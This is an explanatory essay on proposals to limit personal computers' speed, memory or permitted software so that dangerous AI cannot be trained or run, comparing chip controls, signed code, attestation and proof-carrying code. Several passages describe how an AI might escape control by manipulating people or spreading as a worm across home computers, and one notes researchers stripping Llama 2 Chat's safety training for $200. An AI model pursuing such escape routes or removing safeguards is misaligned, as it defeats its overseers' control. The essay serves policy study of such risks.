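# Limiting the speed and software of personal computers to prevent dangerous AI

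## What is proposed, and how computing power relates to dangerous AI

Some people who worry about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) want to limit the computers that ordinary people own. One proposal is for manufacturers to cap a personal computer's speed, memory or both, so that it is too weak to create or host a dangerous AI system. Berglas (2012), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, asked for machines about as powerful as the desktops of 1990. Another proposal would leave computing power alone but allow computers to run only software that some authority has approved or that comes with a mathematical proof of safety. iPhones and game consoles already block programs that lack the right cryptographic signature, though their makers added this restriction for commercial and security reasons. No government appears to impose either limit on personal computers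 for the sake of AI safety.

The most extreme danger people fear from AI is artificial superintelligence, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A more immediate fear is that people might use AI to design a pathogen or write a computer virus. Whether weaker computers would reduce these dangers depends on how much computing each one requires, and making an AI model takes vastly more than using one.

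### Making a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights. A program repeatedly feeds data through the model, compares the output with what it should have been, and slightly adjusts the weights. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, has 7.2 billion weights, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. At two bytes each, they take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. A computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to run a model at a useful speed, so limiting memory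 effectively limits the size of model it can run.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so adding up a shopping bill of eleven items takes ten FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. A person who adds one item every two seconds works at half a FLOP/s. FLOP measure how much computing a job takes and FLOP/s measure how fast a machine does it, much as miles measure distance and miles per hour measure speed.

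Most AI work runs on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once, such as the graphics card in a gaming PC. GPUs were made to draw pictures until researchers found, around 2010, that the same kind of arithmetic suits AI training. Manufacturers now also build AI chips, meant mainly for AI work in data centres. Chips are usually compared with NVIDIA's H100, which does 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and has 80 gigabytes of memory. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so their speeds can be compared fairly only at the same precision. Scher and colleagues use the H100's 16-bit speed as a unit of computing capacity, called the H100-equivalent.

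A short formula ties the units together:

C = N × s × u × t

Here C is the size of the job in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is the rated speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed the job achieves, and t is the time in seconds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its cost estimates assume that u is 30%. On those figures, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would need eleven weeks.

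A speed limit lowers only s, the speed of each computer. Someone can partly make up for this by using more computers or running them for longer, and a better algorithm reduces C, the amount of computation needed.

### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information. Once someone has published an algorithm, anybody can copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

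Chips are more like ordinary goods. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while it is running one job it cannot run another. An inspector can count chips and read their speed off a specification sheet. Large collections of them are also hard to hide, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Very few companies can make the chips. When they wrote, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Berglas had made the core of this argument years earlier, reasoning that a small team anywhere might write the decisive program but could not make a modern chip in a garage.

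The argument for regulating chips at the factory also applies to personal computers. A handful of plants make the best processors for laptops and phones too, so a rule on what leaves the plant could reach nearly every new machine. The argument about detection does not apply, because a laptop draws about as much power as a light bulb and sits in somebody's house. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips were under 1% of all high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced, which gives some idea of how many more devices a regulator of ordinary computers would have to deal with. Inspectors can visit data centres, but a limit on personal computers would have to be built into each machine before sale and keep working without supervision.

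### Three dangers a limit might address

**Training a dangerous model at home.** Training a large general-purpose model is well beyond a personal computer today. The think tank IAPS estimated in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer GPUs in 2025. If that ratio holds for the H100, a data-centre GPU, a single gaming card would need about 6,000 years to train GPT-4.

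Some specialised models take much less computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, according to Sastry and colleagues. On the same assumptions as before, eight top gaming cards, together costing under $20,000, could do that much arithmetic in about four years. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but there was enough concern about small biological models that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for them, a thousandth of its general threshold.

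Algorithms also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After six more years at that rate, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take about 700 times less computation, and a single H100 could do it in three years instead of 2,100. This is why they warn that ordinary consumer computers would "eventually become dangerous" if research went on unchecked. They would restrict the research rather than monitor the computers, because they doubt such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same conclusion in *Why a research ban?*, a section of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect controls to become onerous, and to fail sooner, once powerful AI can be trained on common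 hardware.

A cap on speed or memory would directly limit AI training at home, since training takes more computation than anything else people do with AI. A rule that only approved software may run would also limit it, provided the machine can recognise a training program. Controls on AI chips alone are enough as long as training a dangerous model requires those chips, but this may not last, because better algorithms are reducing the computation that training needs.

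**Misusing a model that someone else trained.** The developer has already paid for the training, which is the expensive part. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that one top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months before. It cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. For all open-weight models, including those too big for a gaming card, Epoch AI put the average lag behind the best closed models since January 2026 at four months. Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its safety training. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU, after which the model answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

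A speed limit offers limited protection against someone using a downloaded model to plan an attack, because they can wait ten minutes for an answer that would take one minute on a machine ten times faster. A memory limit would be more effective, but it would have to be severe. Mistral 7B needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but users routinely compress weights to half a byte each, which reduces the requirement to less than four gigabytes. Any cap that shut out a model of that size would shut out most laptops now on sale. Allowing only approved software seems better suited to this danger, but a downloaded model is a file of numbers rather than a program, so the machine would have to vet either the numbers or the program that reads them. Controls on AI chips can prevent the creation of the next open-weight model but not the use of copies people have already downloaded.

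Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that a future AI model could copy itself onto other people's computers like a worm, breaking into one system after another. Berglas described the same risk as an intelligent botnet, a botnet being a large set of hijacked computers under one controller. The worry is that such a program could do damage and that nobody could switch it off while it was running in a million homes.

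When an AI spreads as a worm, the owner of an infected computer is a victim. A limit meant to stop home training or misuse has to hold against the owner, who has physical access to the machine and as much time as they like, but a limit meant to stop a worm has to hold only against an intruder, and the owner will welcome it. The signature checks that phones already use are aimed at roughly this problem. Caps on speed and memory would instead make each infected machine less able to run the AI. Controls on AI chips would not keep a worm off laptops, but they could deny it the fast, well-connected machines on which a large model runs best.

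### Three targets that debate confuses

People who argue about these limits often have different machines in mind. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a recommended policy called Plan A, under which governments would register and inspect the factories, buyers and data centres that handle AI chips. Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia". Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Among other questions, he addressed whether people would need a licence to buy a laptop, which Plan A would not require.

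The broadest proposals would limit every computer, including laptops, phones, desktops and anything else with a capable processor. Berglas proposes this, as does Cogliati (2025) in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*.

Data-centre AI chips are the narrowest target. Quoted prices for an H100 range from $30,000 to $40,000, and hardly anyone has one at home. Proposals aimed at these chips usually exempt small holdings. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

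Most of the confusion is about powerful consumer GPUs, which fall between ordinary personal computers and data-centre hardware. IAPS found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and deliver three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. US export rules, as IAPS described them, separate the two kinds of GPU largely by whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in data centers", which depends on the maker's intentions and advertising. IAPS advised keeping this test for the time being because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. Scher and colleagues agree that there is no clear dividing line. Their draft adds up total capacity instead, so a large enough networked cluster of gaming cards would also count.

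Alexander offers readers a simple test: a device that cost less than $40,000 does not contain this type of chip. That is true, and it settles the question for laptops, but a gaming card can still train models at perhaps a third of the speed of such a chip. Plan A leaves gaming cards alone for now. It says, however, that if production of consumer hardware seemed on track to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI.

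People hold four positions on these targets. Some would make all computers less powerful, some would restrict computers to approved software without reducing their power, some would control AI chips but not ordinary computers, and some oppose any lock on a computer that a person owns. They disagree about values and about four questions that evidence can help answer: how much AI work personal computers can do, whether a limit built into a chip can withstand its owner's attempts to remove it, whether a computer can be made to distinguish safe software from dangerous software, and whether a black market would make the rules ineffective.

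## The case for making all computers less powerful

Anthony Berglas first set out the case for less powerful computers in 2008 and revised it in January 2012. He feared a program that could write software about as well as people do. Such a program could improve a copy of itself, and that copy could improve the next, so the programs might go from barely intelligent to far beyond human ability in a short time. He looked for something this process needs that people could withhold.

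Berglas did not think software could be the limit on AI. The whole human genome would fit on an old audio CD, which holds about 700 megabytes. Only about 1.5% of DNA encodes genes, and he guessed that a tenth of that has anything to do with intelligence. People and chimpanzees differ in about 1% of it. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.01 megabytes, as much data as a few pages of text. This is a very rough measure of the difference between two minds, since a small genetic change can have large effects as a brain grows. But Berglas needed only the modest conclusion that a few clever insights might be enough to solve AI quite suddenly.

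Chips were the ingredient a small team could not produce itself, so he proposed banning the production of faster ones, which would "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power".

He then concluded that this might come too late. Ordinary computers of the time could understand speech almost as well as people, and he estimated that speech takes up well over 0.01% of the brain. A machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop should therefore match a whole brain, and a supercomputer or a large set of hijacked computers might already come close. He therefore wanted, ideally, to destroy existing processors and make new ones weaker. His target was a 10 megahertz processor with 1 megabyte of memory, about a thousand times weaker than the computers of 2012. By his estimate, matching a brain would then take up to ten million machines instead of ten thousand.

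Berglas called this a crude solution that might delay disaster by a few decades or centuries. He added that it would not stop research into making AI friendly to people, though he thought the hope of achieving this was probably wishful thinking.

### Looking for a computer that is certainly safe

Berglas chose his limit because the machines of 1990 were weak and still useful. He did not show that AI could not run on one. Josh Cogliati has tried to find a limit with that property. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and in particular with an AGI that escapes its makers' control. He concludes that 64 KiB of total storage is definitely too little for one and that 2 MiB is very likely too little. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, a MiB is 1,024 of those, and a byte holds about one letter.)

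The derivation is in an earlier draft, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*. Cogliati could think of three ways for an AGI to escape: manipulating people, manipulating its physical surroundings, or taking over other computers. Manipulating people requires fluent language. A person knows perhaps 20,000 words, and a plain list of 10,000 English words takes up 75,880 bytes, more than the 65,536 bytes in 64 KiB. Manipulating the surroundings requires some ability to simulate them. A program that tracks a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules, storing nine four-byte numbers per molecule for both the start and the end of each step, needs 72,000 bytes, which is also more than 64 KiB.

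The argument is weaker at 512 KiB. Language programs usually represent each word by a list of at least 100 numbers. At one byte per number, 512 KiB would hold only about 5,000 words, with no room for anything else. Cogliati offers a further hint in SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that conversed in English and needed roughly half a megabyte. Its vocabulary was under 500 words, and it could talk only about toy blocks.

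This reasoning explains why Cogliati limits storage as well as speed. Waiting longer makes up for a slow machine, but not for one that cannot hold the program and its data, so his claim about 64 KiB is meant to hold however long the program runs. Rewritable disks have to count towards the limit because a program can use them as slow extra memory. Cassette recorders that need a person to press the buttons are less of a worry, as are discs that can be written only once.

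In the 2025 version, Cogliati describes a home computer that would meet the limit. It has a speed of 10 million FLOP/s, 512 KiB of memory and two 720 KiB floppy drives, so its memory and storage total just under 2 MiB. It could perhaps also have a 1,200 bit-per-second modem. People who accepted a licence restricting what they ran might be allowed 1 GiB of memory and a billion FLOP/s.

The third escape route is the weak point, because computer viruses have been taking over machines for decades and a virus can be far smaller than 64 KiB. The limit works by making each captured machine nearly useless, which requires every machine within reach to be small and the connections to be slow. Cogliati allows for this by specifying machines that stand alone or connect by modem. He also says that any official limit should be at least a thousand times below the level thought dangerous, since people could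 link small computers together.

Between the machines he considers safe and those he considers dangerous there is an enormous gap:

| Machine | Memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cogliati's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 (home computer) | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 (1975 supercomputer) | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe from accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B (small hobby computer) | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown; thousands together probably dangerous |
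| IBM Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |
| Top-ten supercomputer (2023) | 1,000 TiB | 60 quadrillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The last machine is 2.4 trillion times faster than the first. Cogliati admits that this safety margin might seem excessive and says he does not know how to reduce it. His main evidence that a Cray-1 is safe is that people have had that much computing power for nearly half a century without producing an AGI. Yet he attributes the lack of an AGI on more powerful machines partly to survivorship bias, since nobody is left to discuss the question in the places where it happened. If that is right, the Cray-1's record is not evidence of safety either. The 64 KiB limit does not have this problem, because it is based on what fits in memory. According to a 2026 entry in Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory*, a Commodore 64 can run a transformer, the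 type of program behind modern chatbots, but that model has 25,000 weights, while Mistral 7B has nearly 300,000 times as many.

Cogliati later described a further difficulty in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*. An AGI that avoids harming others probably needs more hardware than one that doesn't, because it has more to work out. A hardware limit set between the two levels would block only the AGI that avoids harm. A commenter objected that a randomly built AGI is practically certain to be deadly anyway, and Cogliati agreed that in that case the gap makes no difference.

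A limit can be worthwhile even if it makes any AGI that still gets built more dangerous. Suppose that one AGI in ten would be harmless without a limit and none would be with it. The limit then raises the danger from each AGI from 90% to 100%, so it does more good than harm if it reduces the chance that anyone builds an AGI by more than a tenth. With a smaller reduction, it would do more harm than good.

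### Chip factories as the point of control

Both proposals depend on controlling what factories make. Cogliati would shut down advanced chip production and keep only coarser processes. Smaller features on the silicon allow a chip to have more memory and run faster. He estimates that 10-micrometre features are enough to make a desktop like the Commodore 64, and 0.35-micrometre features are enough to make one like the Cray-1.

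*Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is the most detailed study of whether governments could do something like this. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip of a given price doubles about every two years. Gwern argues that governments could slow it by regulating a small number of factories. By his figures, which mostly date from around 2012, a leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and the chipmaker TSMC expected to spend over $26 billion on one it planned to start in 2015. As costs rose, companies dropped out. Twenty could make chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres.

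Chip factories are hard to hide, since one can draw 60 megawatts of power, and they are fragile. In 2010 a voltage dip of less than a tenth of a second stopped a Toshiba memory plant, which took two days to return to full operation and lost a fifth of its output for the quarter. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit about a quarter of the world's hard-drive production, and Gwern estimates that they delayed the fall in drive prices by about two years. Prices never returned to their earlier trend, which he takes as a sign that a disruption can slow a technology permanently.

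Gwern says he cannot make the case that anyone should do this, and he doubts that it would happen. He thinks China's government would be unlikely to agree because it depends on economic growth, and he predicts with near certainty that no country will ever bomb a chip factory to delay AGI.

Cogliati's figures make a better case for halting progress in chipmaking than for reversing it. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, but more can make older ones. Cogliati's 0.35-micrometre (350-nanometre) process is much coarser than the one twenty companies had mastered, and a desktop made with it would still have about four times the memory his 2 MiB limit allows. To hold everyone to the computers of 1985 or 1990, governments would have to close or convert nearly every chip factory in the world, including those that make cheap parts for cars and washing machines.

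Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed dozens of proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and classed Berglas's and Gwern's as "relinquishment", which means abandoning a technology. They judged no proposal of this type viable. They wrote that no society had ever permanently given up a general technology with as many uses as AGI, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect one to do so in future. They also reported that Berglas no longer believed restricting hardware could work.

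The survey gives hardware limits only one short paragraph, so its verdict is on relinquishment in general. "For good" is also a demanding standard. China gave up long-distance seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. Gwern cites both as proof that a determined state can reverse a technology, while Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Both sides are right, but Berglas asked only for decades or centuries, and both policies lasted more than a hundred years. A better objection is that each government was deciding only for its own territory. A limit on computers would need all the chip-making countries to agree, and each would gain by cheating.

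### The comparison with nuclear fuel

Berglas saw controls on nuclear fuel as a precedent for limiting computers. He wrote that making an atomic bomb is relatively easy for someone who has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but that making the fuel is much harder, and controls on it are "why we are alive today". He compared a fast home computer to a safe, affordable car that runs on plutonium. Nobody would welcome such a car, he argued, however high petrol prices were, because it would spread plutonium throughout society.

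Nuclear weapons have spread less than most observers expected at the start of the nuclear age. Gwern counted only eight nuclear states 67 years after Hiroshima, and several countries had abandoned their weapons or programmes. He notes that new nuclear states have built crude bombs, and concludes that governments can suppress the most advanced version of a technology more easily than an old and simple one. By that reasoning, an ordinary laptop chip would soon become harder to suppress, because newer chips overtake it.

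The analogy has other weaknesses. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, and engineers have a discipline, criticality safety, for calculating how much is safe to keep in one place. Cogliati started his work on limits because computing has no such discipline. The safe quantity of computing power is unknown, and it shrinks as algorithms improve. Plutonium also has few civilian uses, so a ban hardly affects ordinary people. And the nuclear regime has kept the number of nuclear states low but has not reduced it to zero. If a single self-improving AI is enough for catastrophe, as Berglas believes, limits on computers could not allow even one exception. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that AGI is much harder to detect than a nuclear programme because it needs less infrastructure. They wrote that before companies began training AI in giant data centres, which are easy to see, but it still applies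 to home computers.

The comparison still shows that states can control a physical bottleneck for decades if they fear what it could lead to. This supports controls on the few factories that make the most advanced chips more than it supports limits on every computer.

### Is hardware the scarce input?

In 2012 Berglas wrote that speed rarely limited AI research and that the real obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the software. He argued that hardware is the only input governments can withhold, whether or not it is what limits progress. Hardware has since turned out to matter more than he supposed. For years better chips drove the improvement in AI, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* describes, and only a few organisations could afford to train the largest models.

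That shows that current methods need a great deal of computing power, not that every method does. This distinction is central to Gwern's essay. His main concern was brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, which needs at least 10^18 FLOP/s by the estimates he cites. An AI designed from scratch might need much less, so he expected slower chips to delay emulation and make designed AI more likely to come first. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AI, once someone had invented it and spent a few years making it efficient. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, and the improved AI then improves the software further. Such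 a loop could continue without faster chips.

In a 2026 online exchange, a participant, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a milder proposal meant to take account of this. He argued that nobody needs to take computers away, because society could stop improving transistors if home machines ever came close to being able to train dangerous AI. He thought total surveillance would not become the only alternative for more than a hundred years. Another participant thought that within 10 to 15 years it might be possible to train today's best models on equipment too small to count as a data centre.

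A simple formula shows what a freeze on chips would achieve:

T = ln F / (ln a + ln h)

Suppose a home computer today is a thousand times too weak to do some dangerous job. If better algorithms cut the computation required by a factor of three each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, and better chips double the speed of home computers every two years, a home computer will be able to do the job in 4.8 years. Freezing chips extends this to 6.3 years. Freezing algorithms while chips keep improving extends it to 20 years.

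So on these trends, halting chip progress adds only about a third to the time available, whatever the size of the gap. It might add somewhat more, because researchers use chips to discover better algorithms, or less, because Moore's law is already faltering by some measures. Habryka accepts that limiting chips is not enough and would restrict research on algorithms too. He expects that cutting off large-scale investment would be sufficient, because individuals working alone would make little progress. Nick Tarleton pointed out that the disagreement depends partly on how an AI that a single PC can train would be discovered. If discovering it requires expensive experiments, governments can block them, but if someone could find it by theory alone, there might be nothing to block until it was too late.

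By the same arithmetic, with chips held fixed, making every computer a thousand times slower, as Berglas wanted, would delay dangerous AI by about six years. Going from a top gaming card of 2022 to Cogliati's 10 million FLOP/s would delay it by about fourteen. No one knows how long algorithms will keep improving, but there must be some minimum speed below which no computer could run a dangerous AI. The best argument for limits as severe as Cogliati's is that a limit below this minimum would work for as long as people enforced it, whereas better algorithms would make a moderate limit less and less effective.

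### What people would lose

Berglas thought people would lose very little by using less powerful computers. In his view, computers reached a plateau in the 1980s, when programmers had already built all the common applications, including word processors, spreadsheets, databases and email. Hardware has since become much faster, but software has become much slower. He said a 10 megahertz machine could still do nearly everything useful. The possible exception was games with high-definition graphics, and he questioned whether those were worth the annihilation of humanity. Slower machines would also force programmers to write cleaner and more reliable code.

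Cogliati is right that the desktops of 1990 were useful and that people ran businesses on them. But his list also includes the web, which did not open to the public until 1991 and has changed a great deal since. A photograph from an ordinary phone has about 12 million pixels and takes up 36 megabytes of memory when opened, so a computer with 1 megabyte could not display it at full size. Sending a compressed 3-megabyte copy through Cogliati's modem would take more than five hours. Video calls, online maps and streaming would be impossible.

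In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati is more open about what people would lose. He says he would gladly trade his computer, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, for one with 512 kilobytes if that removed the risk from AGI and nuclear bombs. He lists what would still work: text email, simple word processing and spreadsheets, programming, and games like those on the first Nintendo console. He also concedes that the world needs computing power to deal with other dangers, such as climate change. Rules on factories would affect weather forecasting, medical scanners and telephone networks as well as home computers, unless governments granted exemptions, and somebody could divert any exempt chip. Gwern expects that even a slowdown would raise the price of processing power and hurt developing countries, among others. He points out that poverty and any delay in economic growth cause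 deaths.

A smaller step backwards would do much less harm. An unsigned article, Daily AI News' *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, argues that if ten years of progress in AI hardware were undone, consumers would lose little except AI itself, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in that time. This is plausible, since people in 2016 already had video calls, maps and online banking. But many laptops sold in 2016 had enough memory for a small language model, since they had 8 gigabytes and a compressed copy of Mistral 7B needs less than four.

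## The case for allowing only approved software

A computer that runs only approved software can be as fast as its maker likes, unlike the slow machines that Berglas and Cogliati want. Its owner loses only the programs that the rule excludes.

A software rule might also last longer than a speed limit. Better algorithms would gradually cancel out a cut in speed, but an unapproved training program would stay blocked however efficient it became. An authority can also revise the list of approved software after people have bought their computers, which is hard to do with a speed limit built into a chip.

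Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed such a rule to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) describes several lines of research into safer AI, then points out that none of them would stop someone from deliberately using an unsafe system. Russell thought it was essentially impossible to police the spread of software, but that governments might be able to require hardware to check each program before running it, because so few companies make high-end chips. Today's computers run anything they don't recognise as malicious. Russell would replace them with machines that "run nothing unless it's known to be safe", which he calls type B. A type-B machine has to recognise only safe programs, whereas antivirus software has to recognise every malicious one, including new ones.

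A program can be approved in three ways. An authority can sign it (signed code), the chip can report what it is running to somebody who decides whether to allow it (attestation), or the program can come with a mathematical proof that it obeys a rule (proof-carrying code). Russell would start with signatures and move to proofs.

### Signed code

A signature lets a computer confirm that a particular authority approved a program. The authority keeps a secret number, called a private key, and chip makers build a matching public key into every chip. To approve a program, the authority calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, which accompanies the program. When someone tries to run the program, the computer calculates the hash again and uses the public key to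 check that the signature matches it. If the signature doesn't match, the computer does not run the program.

Small numbers can show how RSA, a common signature method, works. Suppose that a program's hash is 5 and the authority's private key is 7. The authority raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. To check the signature, the computer uses the public key, which consists of the numbers 3 and 33. It raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the same as the hash. If someone had altered the program so that its hash was 6, the old signature would still give 5, and the computer would reject the program. Real keys have more than 600 digits, to make it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

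A small program in the chip's permanent memory checks the software that starts the computer, which checks the operating system, which checks each application. Much of this chain already exists. According to the essay Keep the Future Human, most modern mobile phones and some laptops have hardware features that let them install only approved operating systems and updates.

A signature on a program is only as reliable as the review that preceded it. Signatures also cover only what the computer treats as a program, and it treats a file of weights as data. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, an online proposal, would address the second problem by having GPUs refuse to load certain models. NVIDIA would add the check to new versions of CUDA, the software that people use to program its GPUs. According to the proposal, people could still run new models on clusters of older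 GPUs, but this would be slower and more expensive.

A list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, since changing one weight out of billions gives the file a new hash. A list of permitted models would not have this weakness, but it would block every model that people train or adjust at home until somebody approved it.

### Attestation

With attestation, the chip reports what software it is running, and someone else decides how to respond. The manufacturer puts a different private key in each chip and keeps a record of the matching public keys. The chip records the software's hash as it loads. Another computer, perhaps one belonging to a regulator, can then send the chip a random number and request a report. The chip signs a message containing the hash and the random number. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report made when the machine was running something else.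 The regulator's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with known hashes.

Attestation restricts a computer's owner only when the owner wants something that depends on the report. For example, an AI company could encrypt its model's weights and send the decryption key only to chips running approved software. Russell suggested that software companies could speed up the change to type-B machines by releasing new versions that run only on those machines. The companies would need something like attestation to know which kind of machine a customer had.

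A regulator could also issue licences that expire, so that a chip stops working unless its reports are satisfactory. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists this kind of licensing among the mechanisms that designers might build into AI chips, along with "workload attestation", which lets a chip's owner make verifiable claims about what the chip has computed.

A chip could report on a computation without revealing the program or its data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss chips that could report how much computation a training run used, how its chips were connected or where they were. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which could limit a training run's total FLOP or the size of its dataset. They could also confirm that a developer had not used certain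 types of training data, without disclosing the data. Several countries would agree on the rules, and a cryptographic mechanism would prevent anyone from adding a restriction that those countries had not agreed to. This safeguard matters to anyone who worries that a government would ban dangerous AI first and other software later.

Some of these checks are possible with cryptography alone, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says that approach takes far too much computation to use for AI at present. It recommends adding a second processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to verify claims about how the chip is used and optionally to enforce them. All these designs are for AI chips, and they depend on the chip resisting tampering by its owner. A version for laptops would have to work in hundreds of millions of homes, many of them with an unreliable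 internet connection or none.

### Proof-carrying code

Signatures and attestation both rely on someone having judged the program. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s, removes the need for that judgment. The programmer supplies a proof that the program obeys a published rule, and the computer checks the proof.

Suppose that a program adds up ten temperatures, stored in memory slots 0 to 9, and that the rule forbids it to read any other slot. Before running the program, the computer works out from the code what must be true for the program to obey the rule, which in this case is that every slot number *i* it uses satisfies 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9. The program's author supplies a proof of this, which might show that *i* starts at 0, rises by 1 each time, and that the program stops reading when *i* reaches 10. The computer checks that each step of the proof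 follows from the code and the earlier steps, so the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty. If someone later changes the program to stop at 11, the proof fails and the computer does not run it.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose hardware that runs only programs with proofs of safety. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false, so people could safely run programs written by an AI they did not trust.

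The scheme is practical only because proofs are much easier to check than to find. A proof 100 symbols long, written in an alphabet of two symbols, is one of 2^100 (about 10^30) possible strings, and in the worst case someone looking for it has to try them all. Checking a proof takes a number of steps roughly proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker with only 300 lines of code, written for a mathematical system called Metamath. A computer could also remember which programs it had checked, so it would need to check each one only once.

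Finding proofs has been the hard part. Programmers have proved that a small operating system kernel, seL4, is correct, but this took enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over this work, partly by dividing proofs into pieces. Finding two proofs of 50 binary symbols separately means searching 2^50 + 2^50 strings, about 2 × 10^15, instead of the roughly 10^30 for a single proof of 100 symbols. Their optimism about AI and proofs has held up well, as AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics.

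Tegmark and Omohundro have both continued to develop the idea. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which a person specifies exactly what a program should do and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Omohundro has since written that AI will probably soon make verified software quick and cheap to produce, and that people should prepare for this, including by working on the hardware that AI runs on.

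Tegmark and Omohundro are less clear about how many computers they want to restrict. The 2023 paper proposes requiring the checks on "sufficiently powerful hardware". Its first priorities are nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories that make those GPUs. It does not mention laptops. But in a talk reproduced by the language-learning site Kekenet, Tegmark says that he and Omohundro envision proof checkers in "all our compute hardware".

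They expect the check on computers to work alongside checks on other machines. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their proposal, the GPU would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesis machine would not make an unsafe sequence and the drone would not fly. If the other checks were reliable, a home computer that sometimes ran a dangerous program would be less disastrous.

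Russell prefers proofs to signatures because proofs would not need "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". This is an advantage, but somebody still has to write the rule that programs must satisfy. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug regulation, in which a company has to show that a drug meets safety standards before selling it. Society would agree on the standards for AI, and hardware would enforce them automatically. Unlike a drug regulator, however, a proof checker cannot use judgement when the evidence is unclear. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that chips could require a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, who could shut down an AI system by withholding them, but this would bring back the authority that Russell hoped to avoid.

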